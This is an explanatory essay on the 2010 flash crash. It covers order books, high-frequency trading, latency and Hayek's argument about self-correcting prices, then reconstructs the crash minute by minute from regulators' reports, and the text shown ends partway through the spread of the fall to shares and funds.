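# The 2010 flash crash and machine-speed markets as evidence about decentralized order

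## How electronic markets trade, and how fast

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell within minutes and reversed almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that the main stock indices, already more than 4 percent below the previous day's close, dropped another 5 to 6 percent before rebounding. Markets are a standard example of order that nobody directs, and during the crash that order failed for a few minutes while programs did most of the trading.

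### The order book

An electronic exchange is at its core a computer that keeps a list. The list, called the limit order book, holds the waiting offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Take an invented share with this book:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.05 | 500 |
| Sell | $20.03 | 600 |
| Sell | $20.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $20.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 500 |
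| Buy | $19.97 | 400 |

Every line consists of limit orders. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book until someone on the other side agrees to that price. The bid-ask spread, here two cents, is the gap between the best buying price (the bid) and the best selling price (the ask). Market depth is the number of shares waiting near the current price, here 1,200 on the buying side.

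Now someone sends a market order to sell 800 shares. A market order specifies no price, so the exchange executes it at once against the highest bids in the book. The seller gets $20.00 for 300 shares and $19.99 for 500, and both lines disappear. The best bid is now $19.97, the spread has widened from two cents to five, and depth on the buying side has shrunk to 400 shares, though nothing has happened to the company. If 5,000 shares had been waiting at $20.00, the same order would have left the best bid where it was. Liquidity is the traders' term for how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far.

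Suppose also that an investor has left a stop-loss order on 600 shares at $19.99, an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to that level. The trade at $19.99 turns it into a market order. The first 400 shares sell at $19.97, and the other 200 sell at the next bid down. If that bid is a stub quote, an offer to buy at an absurd price such as one cent that a dealer posts only to satisfy a quoting duty, they sell for a cent each. Any other stop-loss orders triggered on the way down add to the selling.

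Some exchanges guarded against this in 2010. BATS, for example, cancelled any part of a market order that would trade more than 50 cents or 5 percent, whichever was greater, away from the best price on any exchange when the order arrived. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes the rule. Under it, the last 200 shares would have stayed unsold, but trades at a penny still went through on 6 May.

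Traders can cancel a limit order any time before it trades, so the depth shown in an order book may disappear before anyone can trade against it. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee warned in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that order books can empty and prices can crash even without an extraordinary event, because orders arrive so fast and traders can withdraw them instantly.

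The most important order book for the 2010 crash is that of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract sets a price now for a purchase at a later date; holders of the E-mini settle the difference in cash. One contract represents $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where an average of about 2.1 million contracts changed hands each day in April 2010. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, prices move in steps of a quarter of an index point ($12.50 a contract), and everyone can see the quantities waiting up to ten steps either side of the last trade, but not who posted them.

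### Who trades

Long-term investors, such as pension funds, mutual funds and private savers, trade because they want to own an asset or get rid of it. A large fund's order is often far bigger than the depth of the book, so brokers use programs that split a "parent" order into many small "child" orders and send them to the exchanges over time.

Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers trade with each side as it arrives. A market maker might offer to buy at $20.00 and sell at $20.02, gaining two cents on each share it buys and sells. If the price drops to $19.90 after it buys but before it sells, it is down ten cents a share, five times the hoped-for gain. Market makers keep their holdings small to limit this risk. Kirilenko and colleagues examined account-level records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. They found that the combined net position of all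 accounts acting as go-betweens within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, about 0.3 percent of an ordinary day's volume.

Arbitrageurs look for two prices that ought to match and do not. They buy the cheaper thing and sell the dearer one.

A high-frequency trader (HFT) is a firm whose programs trade very often, hold small positions for short periods and compete on speed. The CFTC and SEC staff acknowledged that the term has no settled definition, and an HFT may act as a market maker, an arbitrageur or both. According to the staff, HFTs commonly cancel many orders soon after submitting them and hold almost nothing overnight, and some make more than a million trades a day. HFTs also use colocation, placing their own computers inside the exchange's data centre. Brokers and banks began using colocation around 2006, according to *25 Years of IPO*, a history by the German exchange operator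 Deutsche Börse. Press estimates for 2009 attributed half or more of US share volume to HFTs. The staff also noted that every safety check in a trading program slows it down, which gives firms that compete on speed a reason to use few checks.

Fast traders did not behave like ordinary market makers in the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues compared holdings with prices second by second. Market makers sold into rising prices and bought into falling ones, as the textbook has it, while HFTs bought in the same seconds in which the price rose. On 3 to 5 May, after a second in which HFTs were net buyers, the price went up in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty. This pattern fits a theory in which the fastest firms trade against stale quotes, meaning waiting offers whose owners have not yet updated the price for new public information. (A firm that was merely good at forecasting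 would leave a similar trace.)

None of these firms had to keep buying in a falling market. By contrast, until 2008 the New York Stock Exchange assigned each stock to a "specialist", a dealer who ran its auctions on the trading floor. Specialists had a formal duty to trade with their own money to keep the market orderly, and a second duty to refrain from trades that did not serve that end. Both duties applied only "so far as practicable", so even specialists did not have to buy without limit. In 2008, under pressure from electronic rivals, the exchange replaced them with designated market makers, who must quote at the best national price for part of the day but do not have the second duty.

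Other exchanges let members register as market makers but did not require them to. Those who registered had to quote continuously on both sides, but could do so at any price. An older rule had required quotes "reasonably related to the prevailing market", but it was removed after exchanges argued that competition and automation had made it unnecessary. Without it, a bid of one cent met the requirement. After the crash, new minimum quoting requirements effectively ended such "stub quotes". The E-mini had no market-maker duties.

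InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* (2010) reported that by September 2010, fifteen years of SEC policy had produced 11 competing exchanges and hundreds of computer-driven traders, and had virtually eliminated the old dealers. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee took a similar view of the dealers' obligations. The human share of trading kept shrinking afterward. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares price spikes across the years, treats trading in 2007 and 2008 as a mix of human and machine, and trading in 2014 and 2021 as almost purely machine.

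### How futures, funds and shares stay in line

An investor can buy the S&P 500 in at least three ways: through the E-mini, through the individual stocks in the index, or through SPY. SPY is an exchange-traded fund (ETF), meaning it holds a basket of assets and its own shares trade on an exchange. One SPY share costs about a tenth of the index. With the index at 1,100, 500 SPY shares or one E-mini contract would be worth about $55,000.

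Suppose heavy selling pushes the E-mini down to 1,098 while SPY stays at $110. An arbitrageur buys one contract, worth $54,900, and sells 500 SPY shares for $55,000. Once the two prices meet again, the arbitrageur has made $100 before costs. (The example leaves out the small regular gap that interest and dividends keep between the two.) Many such trades raise the E-mini and lower SPY until the gap closes. They also move part of the original selling from the E-mini's order book into SPY's. Arbitrageurs who sell the individual shares instead of SPY move some of it into those shares' order books as well.

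A second mechanism ties SPY's price to the value of the shares it holds. Certain large dealers, called authorized participants, can give an ETF a basket of the underlying shares in exchange for a large block of new ETF shares, say 50,000, or do the reverse. If the ETF trades below the value of its basket, a dealer can buy ETF shares, exchange a block of them for the basket and sell the basket at a profit. Often the possibility of this exchange is enough to keep the prices close, because market makers buy the underpriced ETF and hedge by selling something equivalent. All of this depends on being able to trade both sides at known prices, so a dealer who cannot tell what the basket will sell for has little reason to buy the ETF.

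The E-mini usually moves first. CME Group says it fell slightly ahead of SPY on 6 May 2010, though CME Group owns the exchange where the E-mini trades and has an interest in saying so. Kirilenko and colleagues cite independent work from 2003 by the economist Joel Hasbrouck, who found that the E-mini contributed more to price discovery than any other US stock index product.

The futures and the shares also trade in different places. CME's computers are in Aurora, Illinois. The United States now has 17 share exchanges, and nearly all of them match orders in northern New Jersey (Borrill 2026, *Engineered Simultaneity*). A 2005 rule bars each exchange from trading at a worse price than one displayed on another, so brokers' programs constantly pass orders between them. The SEC proposed dropping the rule in June 2026.

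### The scale of times

Latency is the delay between an event, such as a price change, and a trader's order reaching the exchange. A millisecond is a thousandth of a second, a microsecond a millionth and a nanosecond a billionth.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A person responds to an expected visual signal | 250 milliseconds |
| A message goes from Aurora to New Jersey by fast fibre | 6.65 milliseconds |
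| The same message goes by microwave | about 4 milliseconds |
| An order passes from network card to matching engine at Eurex | about 12 microseconds |
| The fastest firms reply to a Eurex price message | under 2.83 microseconds |
| Specialised hardware starts an order in a benchmark test | 13.9 nanoseconds |

Distance sets a minimum delay between the futures and share markets. By Borrill's calculation, light takes 3.94 milliseconds to travel the 1,180 kilometres between them. The fibre figure comes from *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), which traces how traders then moved to microwave towers. A-Team Insight's *McKay Brothers Builds Out Low Latency Microwave Connectivity* gives one network operator's 2014 target as a round trip of under 8.00 milliseconds between Aurora and Carteret, New Jersey, which is within about 2 percent of the physical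 limit. Nobody in New Jersey can know that the offers on SPY are out of date until about four milliseconds after the E-mini moves.

Inside an exchange the delays are some hundreds of times shorter. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that the matching engine at Eurex, a large European derivatives exchange, can start on about 300 orders per millisecond, while in a burst orders may reach the system's entrance at a rate of 8,000 per millisecond. A queue then forms, so placing or cancelling an order takes longer exactly when prices are moving. At CME, a similar delay arises when the exchange publishes its data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of data on Nasdaq-100 futures and finds that the engine often handles successive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond, but publishes at most one packet of market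 data every 7.5 microseconds. A good trading system needs only about one microsecond to update its own copy of the order book.

At Eurex, about ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 nanoseconds of that, which leaves each firm no more than 43. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) uses records from another exchange, where the fastest reactions came about 29 microseconds after an event. Nearly all of that time was spent in transit and in the exchange's machinery. The last line of the table is a 2024 result from the benchmarking body STAC, which timed a chip-based system from the last piece of data it needed to the first bit of its order.

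Some firms begin sending an order while the price message is still arriving. If the rest of the message gives them no reason to trade, they redirect the order in flight to an address where the exchange discards it. Eurex set up such addresses in 2020 because useless messages were loading its system. According to the consultancy Celent, the firm Mosaic Finance read Deutsche Börse's data as showing that the fastest reaction times had fallen from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years, and concluded that someone was gaming the system. Eurex allows early sending but denies that the abusive form Mosaic describes exists. Effective 20 April 2026, it changed how it limits messages, and traders told Global Trading that this shuts down the disputed technique (*Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*).

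The human figure is the median for healthy volunteers in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*; their median reaction time to a sound was 209 milliseconds. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) note in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* that Francis Galton measured reaction times under 190 milliseconds in young people in the nineteenth century, and that delays in computer equipment partly explain why modern results are slower. The difference hardly matters here, because in 250 milliseconds a microwave signal can travel between Aurora and New Jersey and back about thirty times, and Eurex's engine, at its burst rate, could begin processing 75,000 orders.

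People can intervene only as fast as they can judge what is happening, so reflexes are the wrong measure of their speed. The fall on 6 May 2010 lasted minutes, which gave people time to press a key, but they needed longer to judge whether the prices were real. According to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, many high-frequency programs shut down that afternoon and stayed off until senior staff had reviewed the situation and restarted them by hand.

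## When markets correct themselves, and what speed changes

Part of the case for leaving markets to run themselves is that they can correct mistakes without anyone in charge. When a price is wrong, anyone who notices can profit by trading against it, and the trade pushes the price back toward where it should be. The 2010 crash and the episodes after it test whether this still holds when programs trade faster than people can step in.

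### Hayek on prices and knowledge

The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who set out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) to explain why a central planner could not do the work of a market. A planner might collect scientific knowledge by appointing the right experts. But an economy also runs on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Those facts change from day to day, and turning them into statistics loses the details that matter. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision, but that person knows little about the rest of the economy and needs some way of taking it into account.

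Hayek used the example of tin to show how prices coordinate people's decisions. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive and its users use less of it. Some of them switch to substitutes, which also become more expensive, so people who use the substitutes cut back too. Tens of thousands of people adjust, though perhaps only a handful know what happened. Hayek thought it very significant that the rest do not need to know.

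Speed was already part of Hayek's case for decentralized markets. He described the economic problem as mainly one of "rapid adaptation" to changing circumstances. He argued that the arbitrageur, who lives off local price differences, does useful work with knowledge "of the fleeting moment", and he complained that people regarded profiting from better communications as almost dishonest. The same argument could be used to defend a trading firm that uses microwave towers to send data faster between Aurora and New Jersey.

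Hayek thought that price changes make people "move in the right direction", though not perfectly. He credited the stability of markets to "constant deliberate adjustments", such as one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver, rather than to random errors cancelling out. A wrong price gets corrected in this way only if somebody notices the error, has the money to trade against it, and does so before too many others have acted on the wrong price. Hayek took this for granted. In his example, the price of tin rises because something real has changed, and tin users economise without needing to know what. But a tin user who doesn't know why the price rose cannot tell a closed mine from a typing error and will use less tin in either case, so errors can spread through the price system as easily as accurate information.

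Some pricing errors also have to remain, because if prices were always right, nobody could profit from correcting them, and the people who keep them right would leave. Farmer and Skouras trace this paradox to Milton Friedman in *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading* (2011), a Foresight review for the British government.

### How strong a correction can be

Suppose the right price of a share is $100 but it trades at $104, an error of $4. If traders remove a fraction *a* of the error in each round, the error after each round is (1 − *a*) times the previous one.

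| *a* | Price after each round, starting from 104 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102, 101, 100.5 |
| 1.5 | 98, 101, 99.5 |
| 2.5 | 94, 109, 86.5 |

With *a* at 0.5, the price approaches 100 from above. At 1.5, it overshoots 100 every time, but by less and less. At 2.5, each correction leaves a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. The error shrinks only if (1 − *a*) is between −1 and 1, so *a* must be between 0 and 2. If *a* is below 0, traders push the price away from 100. At −0.5, for example, it goes from 104 to 106 and then 109.

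The value of *a* can exceed 2 even if no trader is reckless. Five traders might each sell enough to remove half of the error they see. If they act in turn, each seeing the price left by the one before, the error falls from $4 to $2, $1, $0.50, $0.25 and $0.125. If all five act at once on the same price of $104, they move the price by 2.5 times the error, so *a* is 2.5 and the price falls to $94. A loss of market depth can have the same effect. If an order would remove half of the error in a full order book, and four fifths of the waiting offers then disappear, the same order moves the price roughly five times as far.

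The model leaves out an obvious safeguard, the limit order. A trader who knows that the share is worth $100 can refuse to sell for less, and so will never push the price below that. The price overshoots only if traders do not know the right price or use programs that ignore it. According to Farmer and Skouras, such programs are common. Many of the programs that brokers use to carry out large orders time their trades by volume or by the best price on offer, and rely on other traders to work out what the share is worth. If such programs come to dominate a market, there is little reason to expect its prices to be accurate.

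### What delay does

Now let trading run continuously, and let traders act on a price that is T seconds old. They push the price back at a rate of *k* times the error they see:

change in error per second = −*k* × (error T seconds ago)

With *k* = 0.5 per second, traders who see a $4 error move the price back at $2 a second. The table shows what happens if the price has stood at $104 for a while before they start correcting it.

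| Delay T | *k*T | Path of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 | Falls to 100.50 after two seconds, dips to 99.84, settles |
| 2 seconds | 1.0 | Falls to 98.00, rises to 100.95, settles after smaller swings |
| 4 seconds | 2.0 | Falls to 94.00, rises to about 108.30, then drops below 89 |

The traders are equally forceful in all three rows. They calm the market when their delay is one or two seconds but destabilize it when the delay is four, because they keep selling for four seconds after the price has passed $100.

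Price swings die out when *k*T is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow when it is above. At exactly π/2, the price swings around $100 forever at a constant size, and the delay is a quarter of a full swing. When the price passes through $100, traders are still reacting to the last peak, so they push hardest when there is nothing to correct. In symbols, if the error is cos(*k*t), it changes at the rate −*k* sin(*k*t), which is −*k* times the error a quarter of a swing earlier. A quarter of a swing lasts π/(2*k*) seconds, so *k*T = π/2.

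Only the product of *k* and T matters for stability. If traders respond a thousand times more forcefully, with *k* at 500 per second, and see prices one millisecond late, the market settles along the path in the first row, but a thousand times sooner. If the same traders saw prices four milliseconds late, about the time a microwave signal takes to travel between Aurora and New Jersey, they would produce growing swings. These rates are invented, and real firms know their own delays and allow for them. A fast market is therefore as stable as a slow one if everything in it speeds up together, and the danger comes when trading speeds up but the force that should correct it does not.

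People help correct prices, but they have not become faster. Suppose selling triggers more selling, so that a one-cent pricing error doubles every ten seconds. Someone who needs a minute to understand what is happening will by then face an error of 64 cents. If programs speed up the same loop so that the error doubles every second, it will pass $40 after twelve seconds, well before that person understands what is happening.

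### The case for fast trading

On the optimistic view, HFTs do the same job as Hayek's arbitrageurs, but they watch more prices than a person can and act on them sooner, so pricing errors should be smaller and shorter. The main evidence for this is *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014). Their 2013 working paper of the same title describes the data, which cover Nasdaq trades in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009 and show whether each side of a trade was one of 26 HFT firms.

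They used a statistical model to split each share's price, second by second, into a lasting part, which they treated as information, and a fading part, which they treated as error. Overall, high-frequency traders bought when the lasting part was rising and sold when an error had pushed the price too high. One likely source of such errors is a large fund that splits an order into many small purchases, which together push the price too high. A high-frequency trader that sells at that point brings the price back down and saves the fund money.

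HFTs did this with orders that traded immediately against offers already in the book. Other traders tended to take the HFTs' own waiting offers just before the price moved against the HFTs, but this effect was smaller. The effect of the immediate orders was stronger in the tenth of the sample where lasting price changes were most volatile, and HFTs did not pull back on those days.

Brogaard and colleagues also looked for overshooting after 209 economic news announcements. If HFTs had pushed prices too far in the first seconds, prices should have reversed over the next eight seconds or so. Instead, they kept moving in the direction of the HFTs' immediate orders.

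The estimates also suggest a value for *a*. Apart from the effect of the HFTs' own trades, a little under half of a pricing error remained one second later, which puts *a* slightly above 0.5 per second, well within the stable range. But the statistical method assumes that errors die out, so it could not have detected a market in which they grow.

Two other limits matter more for crashes. The authors measured stress by the day, and five terrible minutes, about 1 percent of a trading day, could easily be hidden by the daily average. They also had no market without HFTs for comparison, so they could not say who would have corrected the errors otherwise. Because HFTs could predict prices only three or four seconds ahead, the authors doubted whether the economy gains much from having the information that early.

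Programs may also find new errors sooner. Farmer and Skouras estimate how long a profitable pattern survives from its Sharpe ratio S, the average yearly return of a strategy that exploits it divided by the variability of that return. A trader needs roughly 4/S² years of data to be about 95 percent sure that the pattern is real, and showing investors that it works with real money takes as long again. A pattern with a ratio of 1 should therefore last about eight years. For a ratio near 10, which they cite for one high-frequency market maker, the formula gives about a month. Evidence from slower strategies supports the longer estimate. One strategy bet that similar shares would move back together, and its predictions correlated about 15 percent with later prices in 1975 and still about 5 percent in 1998.

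### The case against

Critics of fast trading mostly accept that it works well on ordinary days. In *The race to zero*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, Haldane (2011) reported that volatility-adjusted spreads on the largest British shares had fallen to about a tenth of their 2004 level. He objected that the liquidity behind those narrow spreads disappears under stress, when investors need it most.

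Haldane's explanation starts from the risk that the price falls before a market maker can sell what it has bought. The spread works like an insurance premium against that risk. Haldane takes the likely range of prices to be proportional to σT^H, where σ is volatility, T is how long the market maker holds the share, and H measures how strongly price moves tend to continue. If each move is independent of the last, H is 0.5, and holding a share fifty times as long makes the range about seven times as wide. If H is 0.9, the range is about 34 times as wide. So when price moves persist, slow market makers must charge much more than fast ones, and they lose business and some leave. If the fast firms then withdraw in a crisis, fewer slow ones remain to replace them.

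The evidence for this in 2011 was thin. Haldane relied on one study for the claim that H had risen above 0.5 over short intervals since about 2005. He also showed that shares in the S&P 500 were more volatile, and moved together more, from 2005 to 2010 than in the previous fifteen years. But the later period includes the financial crisis, and he acknowledged that something other than HFTs could explain the change.

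The argument about human judgment does not depend on those figures. Haldane mentions a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee switched on a program by accident. The firm took 47 minutes to realise it. In *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, Kirilenko and Lo (2013) argue more generally that automated trading can pile up losses before anyone finds the fault, which makes safeguards that rely on experienced people much less effective. Like the CFTC and SEC staff, they also worry that firms competing on speed will skimp on checks. (Kirilenko was the CFTC's chief economist from 2010 to 2012.)

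On the links between markets, Haldane borrows from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents. Perrow thought that serious failures were most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, with so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can stop it. Arbitrage between the E-mini, SPY and the individual shares removes that slack. It keeps prices in line on a normal day, but as Kirilenko and Lo point out, the same links spread disruption quickly on a bad one. If the E-mini is mispriced, arbitrage passes the error on to the shares.

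Farmer and Skouras worry less about speed itself than about the mix of traders. They compare trading strategies to species that live off one another. Some programs, for example, buy when an order book holds many more offers to buy than to sell. Each purchase uses up another offer to sell, so the book becomes more lopsided. The balance returns only when the spread has widened enough to make it worthwhile for market makers to post new offers. Without market makers, the other programs have no way to restore the balance.

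Trouble also comes when too many traders have the same strategy. In August 2007 some of the best-known computer-driven funds lost heavily within days, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Many of these funds bought shares that had fallen behind similar ones and sold shares that had run ahead, which normally corrected prices. According to the explanation that Kirilenko and Lo favour, one or more large funds had to raise cash and closed their positions. That moved prices against every other fund with similar holdings, and some of those closed their positions too, so *a* in the simple model had turned negative.

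This episode suggests that speed is not the whole problem. The worst of it lasted four days, and people had time to talk it over. Many of them sold anyway because they had borrowed to invest and could not wait. Farmer and Skouras had anecdotal evidence that the funds that could hold on made enormous profits afterwards. *Crashes and high frequency trading*, another review in the Foresight series, likewise treats flash crashes as old-fashioned crashes on a shorter time scale, and attributes much of the danger to crowding.

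Fast trading may also weaken the market's ability to correct itself over time. *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015), a law-review article, argues that investors who study companies earn less when they must compete with faster programs, and so have less reason to do the research that keeps prices accurate. Farmer and Skouras add that no firm has much incentive to maintain a program for stabilising the market in rare crashes, since nobody can check that it works until one happens. People deal better with the unexpected, but they can't help if they have already left the business.

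Making markets faster may now bring too little benefit to offset these risks. The London School of Economics' *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?* (2023), a retrospective on the Foresight work, concludes that firms gain even more from being faster than their rivals than people had thought, but that further increases in overall speed no longer improve markets. It recommends replacing continuous trading with auctions.

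### What would count as evidence

Who brought prices back after a flash crash, and when, matters more than the fact that they recovered. Narrow spreads on quiet days do not settle the matter either, since Haldane expects them too. The optimists have a good case if HFTs as a group bought while the price was too low and the recovery began while trading was still under way. Haldane's account fits better if offers to buy vanished as the price fell, and the price began to recover only after a pause in trading or once slower buyers had arrived. Checking this requires records that identify the traders second by second, because daily averages hide the minutes in question.

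Another test of whether markets correct themselves is how linked markets respond to selling. If the E-mini recovers as SPY dips slightly, arbitrage has spread the selling over more buyers and helped the market correct itself. If both keep falling, and buyers withdraw from SPY because they no longer trust its price, the link has spread the damage from the E-mini to SPY.

Counting flash crashes over time would give only limited evidence of what speed changes, because volatility, trading rules and the firms involved have changed while latency has fallen. A more convincing test would be to slow trading in one market, leave a similar one alone, and compare the size and duration of their pricing errors, especially on the worst days.

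## The crash of 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Staff of the CFTC and SEC reconstructed the crash in two reports. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they released the preliminary one on 18 May 2010 and the final one on 30 September. The final report traces the large seller and the HFTs in the E-mini, while the preliminary one gives more detail on individual shares and funds. Both use Eastern time. (Chicago is an hour behind, so CME's own log has the 2:45 pause at 1:45.)

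### A bad day before the crash

The day began with bad news about the European debt crisis. The yearly cost of insuring Greek government bonds against default rose from about 8.4 to 9.4 percent of the sum insured, and soon after 1:00 p.m. the euro dropped sharply against the dollar and the yen. Investors bought gold and US government bonds. By 2:00 the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had fallen 1.5 percent since the opening. By 2:30 the VIX, a measure of expected volatility based on option prices, was 22.5 percent above its opening level. The CFTC and SEC staff described the day up to that point as a significant but not extraordinary down day.

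Liquidity was already shrinking before the large seller arrived. According to the final report, buy orders in the order book of the E-mini, where prices usually move first, fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. In SPY, the fund that tracks the same index, they fell from about $275 million to $220 million.

When a share's price moved too far too quickly, the New York Stock Exchange switched that share from automatic matching to a slower manual auction, a mechanism it called a liquidity replenishment point. The exchange did this for more than a second in over 200 securities between 2:00 and 2:30, and in about 1,000 in the next half hour.

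### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to hedge its large portfolio of shares, so that if the index fell, a gain on the futures would offset part of its loss on the shares. The final report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Overland Park, Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010). Waddell & Reed had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and that it did not intend to disrupt the market.

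The order amounted to only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded on 6 May. But its value, $4.1 billion, was about one and a half times that of all the buy orders waiting in the order book at 2:30. New buyers had to keep arriving for the program to finish without a large fall in price.

A fund that wants to sell this much can give the order to a dealer, enter trades by hand, or use a program that spreads the sale over time. Such a program can take account of price, time and volume, but the company chose one that followed only volume. The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

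On an ordinary day this is a cautious rule. Heavy trading usually means many people want to buy, so a seller who accounts for a small share of it shouldn't move the price much. But volume counts every trade, including when a buyer resells contracts bought a moment earlier. For illustration, suppose 100,000 contracts trade in one minute and the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders then resell contracts to one another until volume doubles to 200,000, the program sells 18,000 in the following minute, even though no new buyers have arrived.

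How far this feedback goes depends on how often the contracts change hands. Let *m* be the number of times that each contract sold by the program trades within a minute, counting the program's own sale, and let all other trading add a steady 100,000 contracts a minute. Then

program's sales this minute = 0.09 × (100,000 + *m* × its sales last minute)

| *m* (invented) | Sales in the first three minutes | Later |
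|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000, then 9,810, then 9,883 | Level off near 9,890 |
| 5 | 9,000, then 13,050, then 14,873 | Level off near 16,360 |
| 12 | 9,000, then 18,720, then 29,218 | Keep growing until the order is complete |

The program's sales level off if 0.09 × *m* is below 1, or fewer than about 11 trades per contract per minute. Above that rate, its own selling creates enough volume to make it sell more every minute. The calculation doesn't include price, so falling prices don't slow its selling as buyers disappear.

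The program finished in about 20 minutes. In the previous twelve months, traders had sold as many contracts in a day only twice, and the same company made one of those sales. That time, it combined manual trading with several programs based on price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

The 9 percent figure explains the difference only in combination with the high trading volume. The CFTC and SEC staff found that volume between 2:30 and 3:00 on 6 May was about ten times the average for that half hour. At ordinary volume, the program would have needed roughly ten times as long under the same rule, or about three hours. Its instructions did not distinguish investors who wanted the contracts from traders who were trying to get rid of them, so trading by either group made it sell faster.

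### The first buyers sell again

At first, HFTs and other short-term traders, long-term investors, and arbitrageurs all bought E-mini contracts. The arbitrageurs sold SPY or the individual shares at the same time.

The HFTs built up a combined net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume, but reduced that holding by only about 2,000. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

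Short-term traders could not have absorbed the imbalance. From 2:32 to 2:45, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. That left a gap of about 30,000 contracts, and on the three previous days these traders had never held more than 6,000 combined. Arbitrageurs had to buy much of the rest, and they sold shares to offset each contract they bought. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the contracts sold in those 13 minutes, so other long-term investors sold more than it did. How much each was to blame is still disputed.

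From the beginning of 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell about 3 percent, and SPY fell about as much. Intermediaries were also becoming less active. The CFTC and SEC staff identified six accounts that regularly traded on both sides of the market and ended up holding little. These accounts took part in about 50 percent of the buying and selling from 2:30 to 2:34 but 46 percent by 2:45:28, which the staff read as a partial withdrawal. Several other very active accounts stopped trading altogether between 2:42 and 2:45.

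### Fourteen seconds, then a pause of five

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, HFTs traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were buying contracts and reselling them to one another almost at once, which the final report compared to a game of hot potato. Volume was high, but by 2:45:27 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts. These were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

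At 2:45:27, several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts within half a second, about one two-thousandth of April's average daily volume, and the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 percent. The bid-ask spread widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. The E-mini had reached its low for the day, 1,056.

At 2:45:28 CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a rule called Stop Logic. If the latest trade would trigger stop-loss orders that would move the price more than six points further, the computers hold all trades for five seconds while new orders come in. Trading resumes if the next trade would take place within six points of the last one. Otherwise the market waits another five seconds.

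One wait was enough. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with 1,753 contracts at 1,056.75, slightly above the low, and the price began to climb.

| Time | E-mini price |
|---|---|
| 2:40 | 1,113 |
| 2:45:27 | 1,056 |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 |
| 2:50 | 1,096 |
| 2:53 | 1,118 |
| End of day | 1,122.50 |

The E-mini lost 57 points in a little over five minutes and regained them all within eight. It ended the day 3.6 percent below the previous day's settlement price. The Dow fell to 9,872.57, about 9 percent below its previous close, and finished down 3.2 percent.

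The timing is strong but incomplete evidence that the pause ended the decline. The price stopped falling exactly when trading stopped, and the final report found that selling pressure eased and interest in buying rose during those five seconds. But the E-mini was also 5 percent cheaper than five minutes earlier, which might have attracted buyers soon even without the pause. CME had used this mechanism, Stop Logic, 28 times in its stock index futures since the start of 2007, mostly during the financial crisis of 2008.

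Trading did not return to normal immediately after the pause. Some of the most active traders told the staff that they had stopped trading within seconds of the pause and returned later. The spread reached about 11 times its usual size when the market reopened and did not return to normal until 2:50:40. By then the price had recovered most of its loss.

At 2:45 the selling program still had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell. It sold them by about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier average pace, while the price rose. Very heavy selling without regard to price was therefore not enough to keep the E-mini down once buyers had come back.

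### Trouble spreads to shares and funds

Arbitrage had meanwhile spread the fall to the share market. SPY fell over 6 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:28. By then, buy orders for it had shrunk to about a quarter of their level at the start of the day, leaving the equivalent of only 1,200 E-mini contracts.

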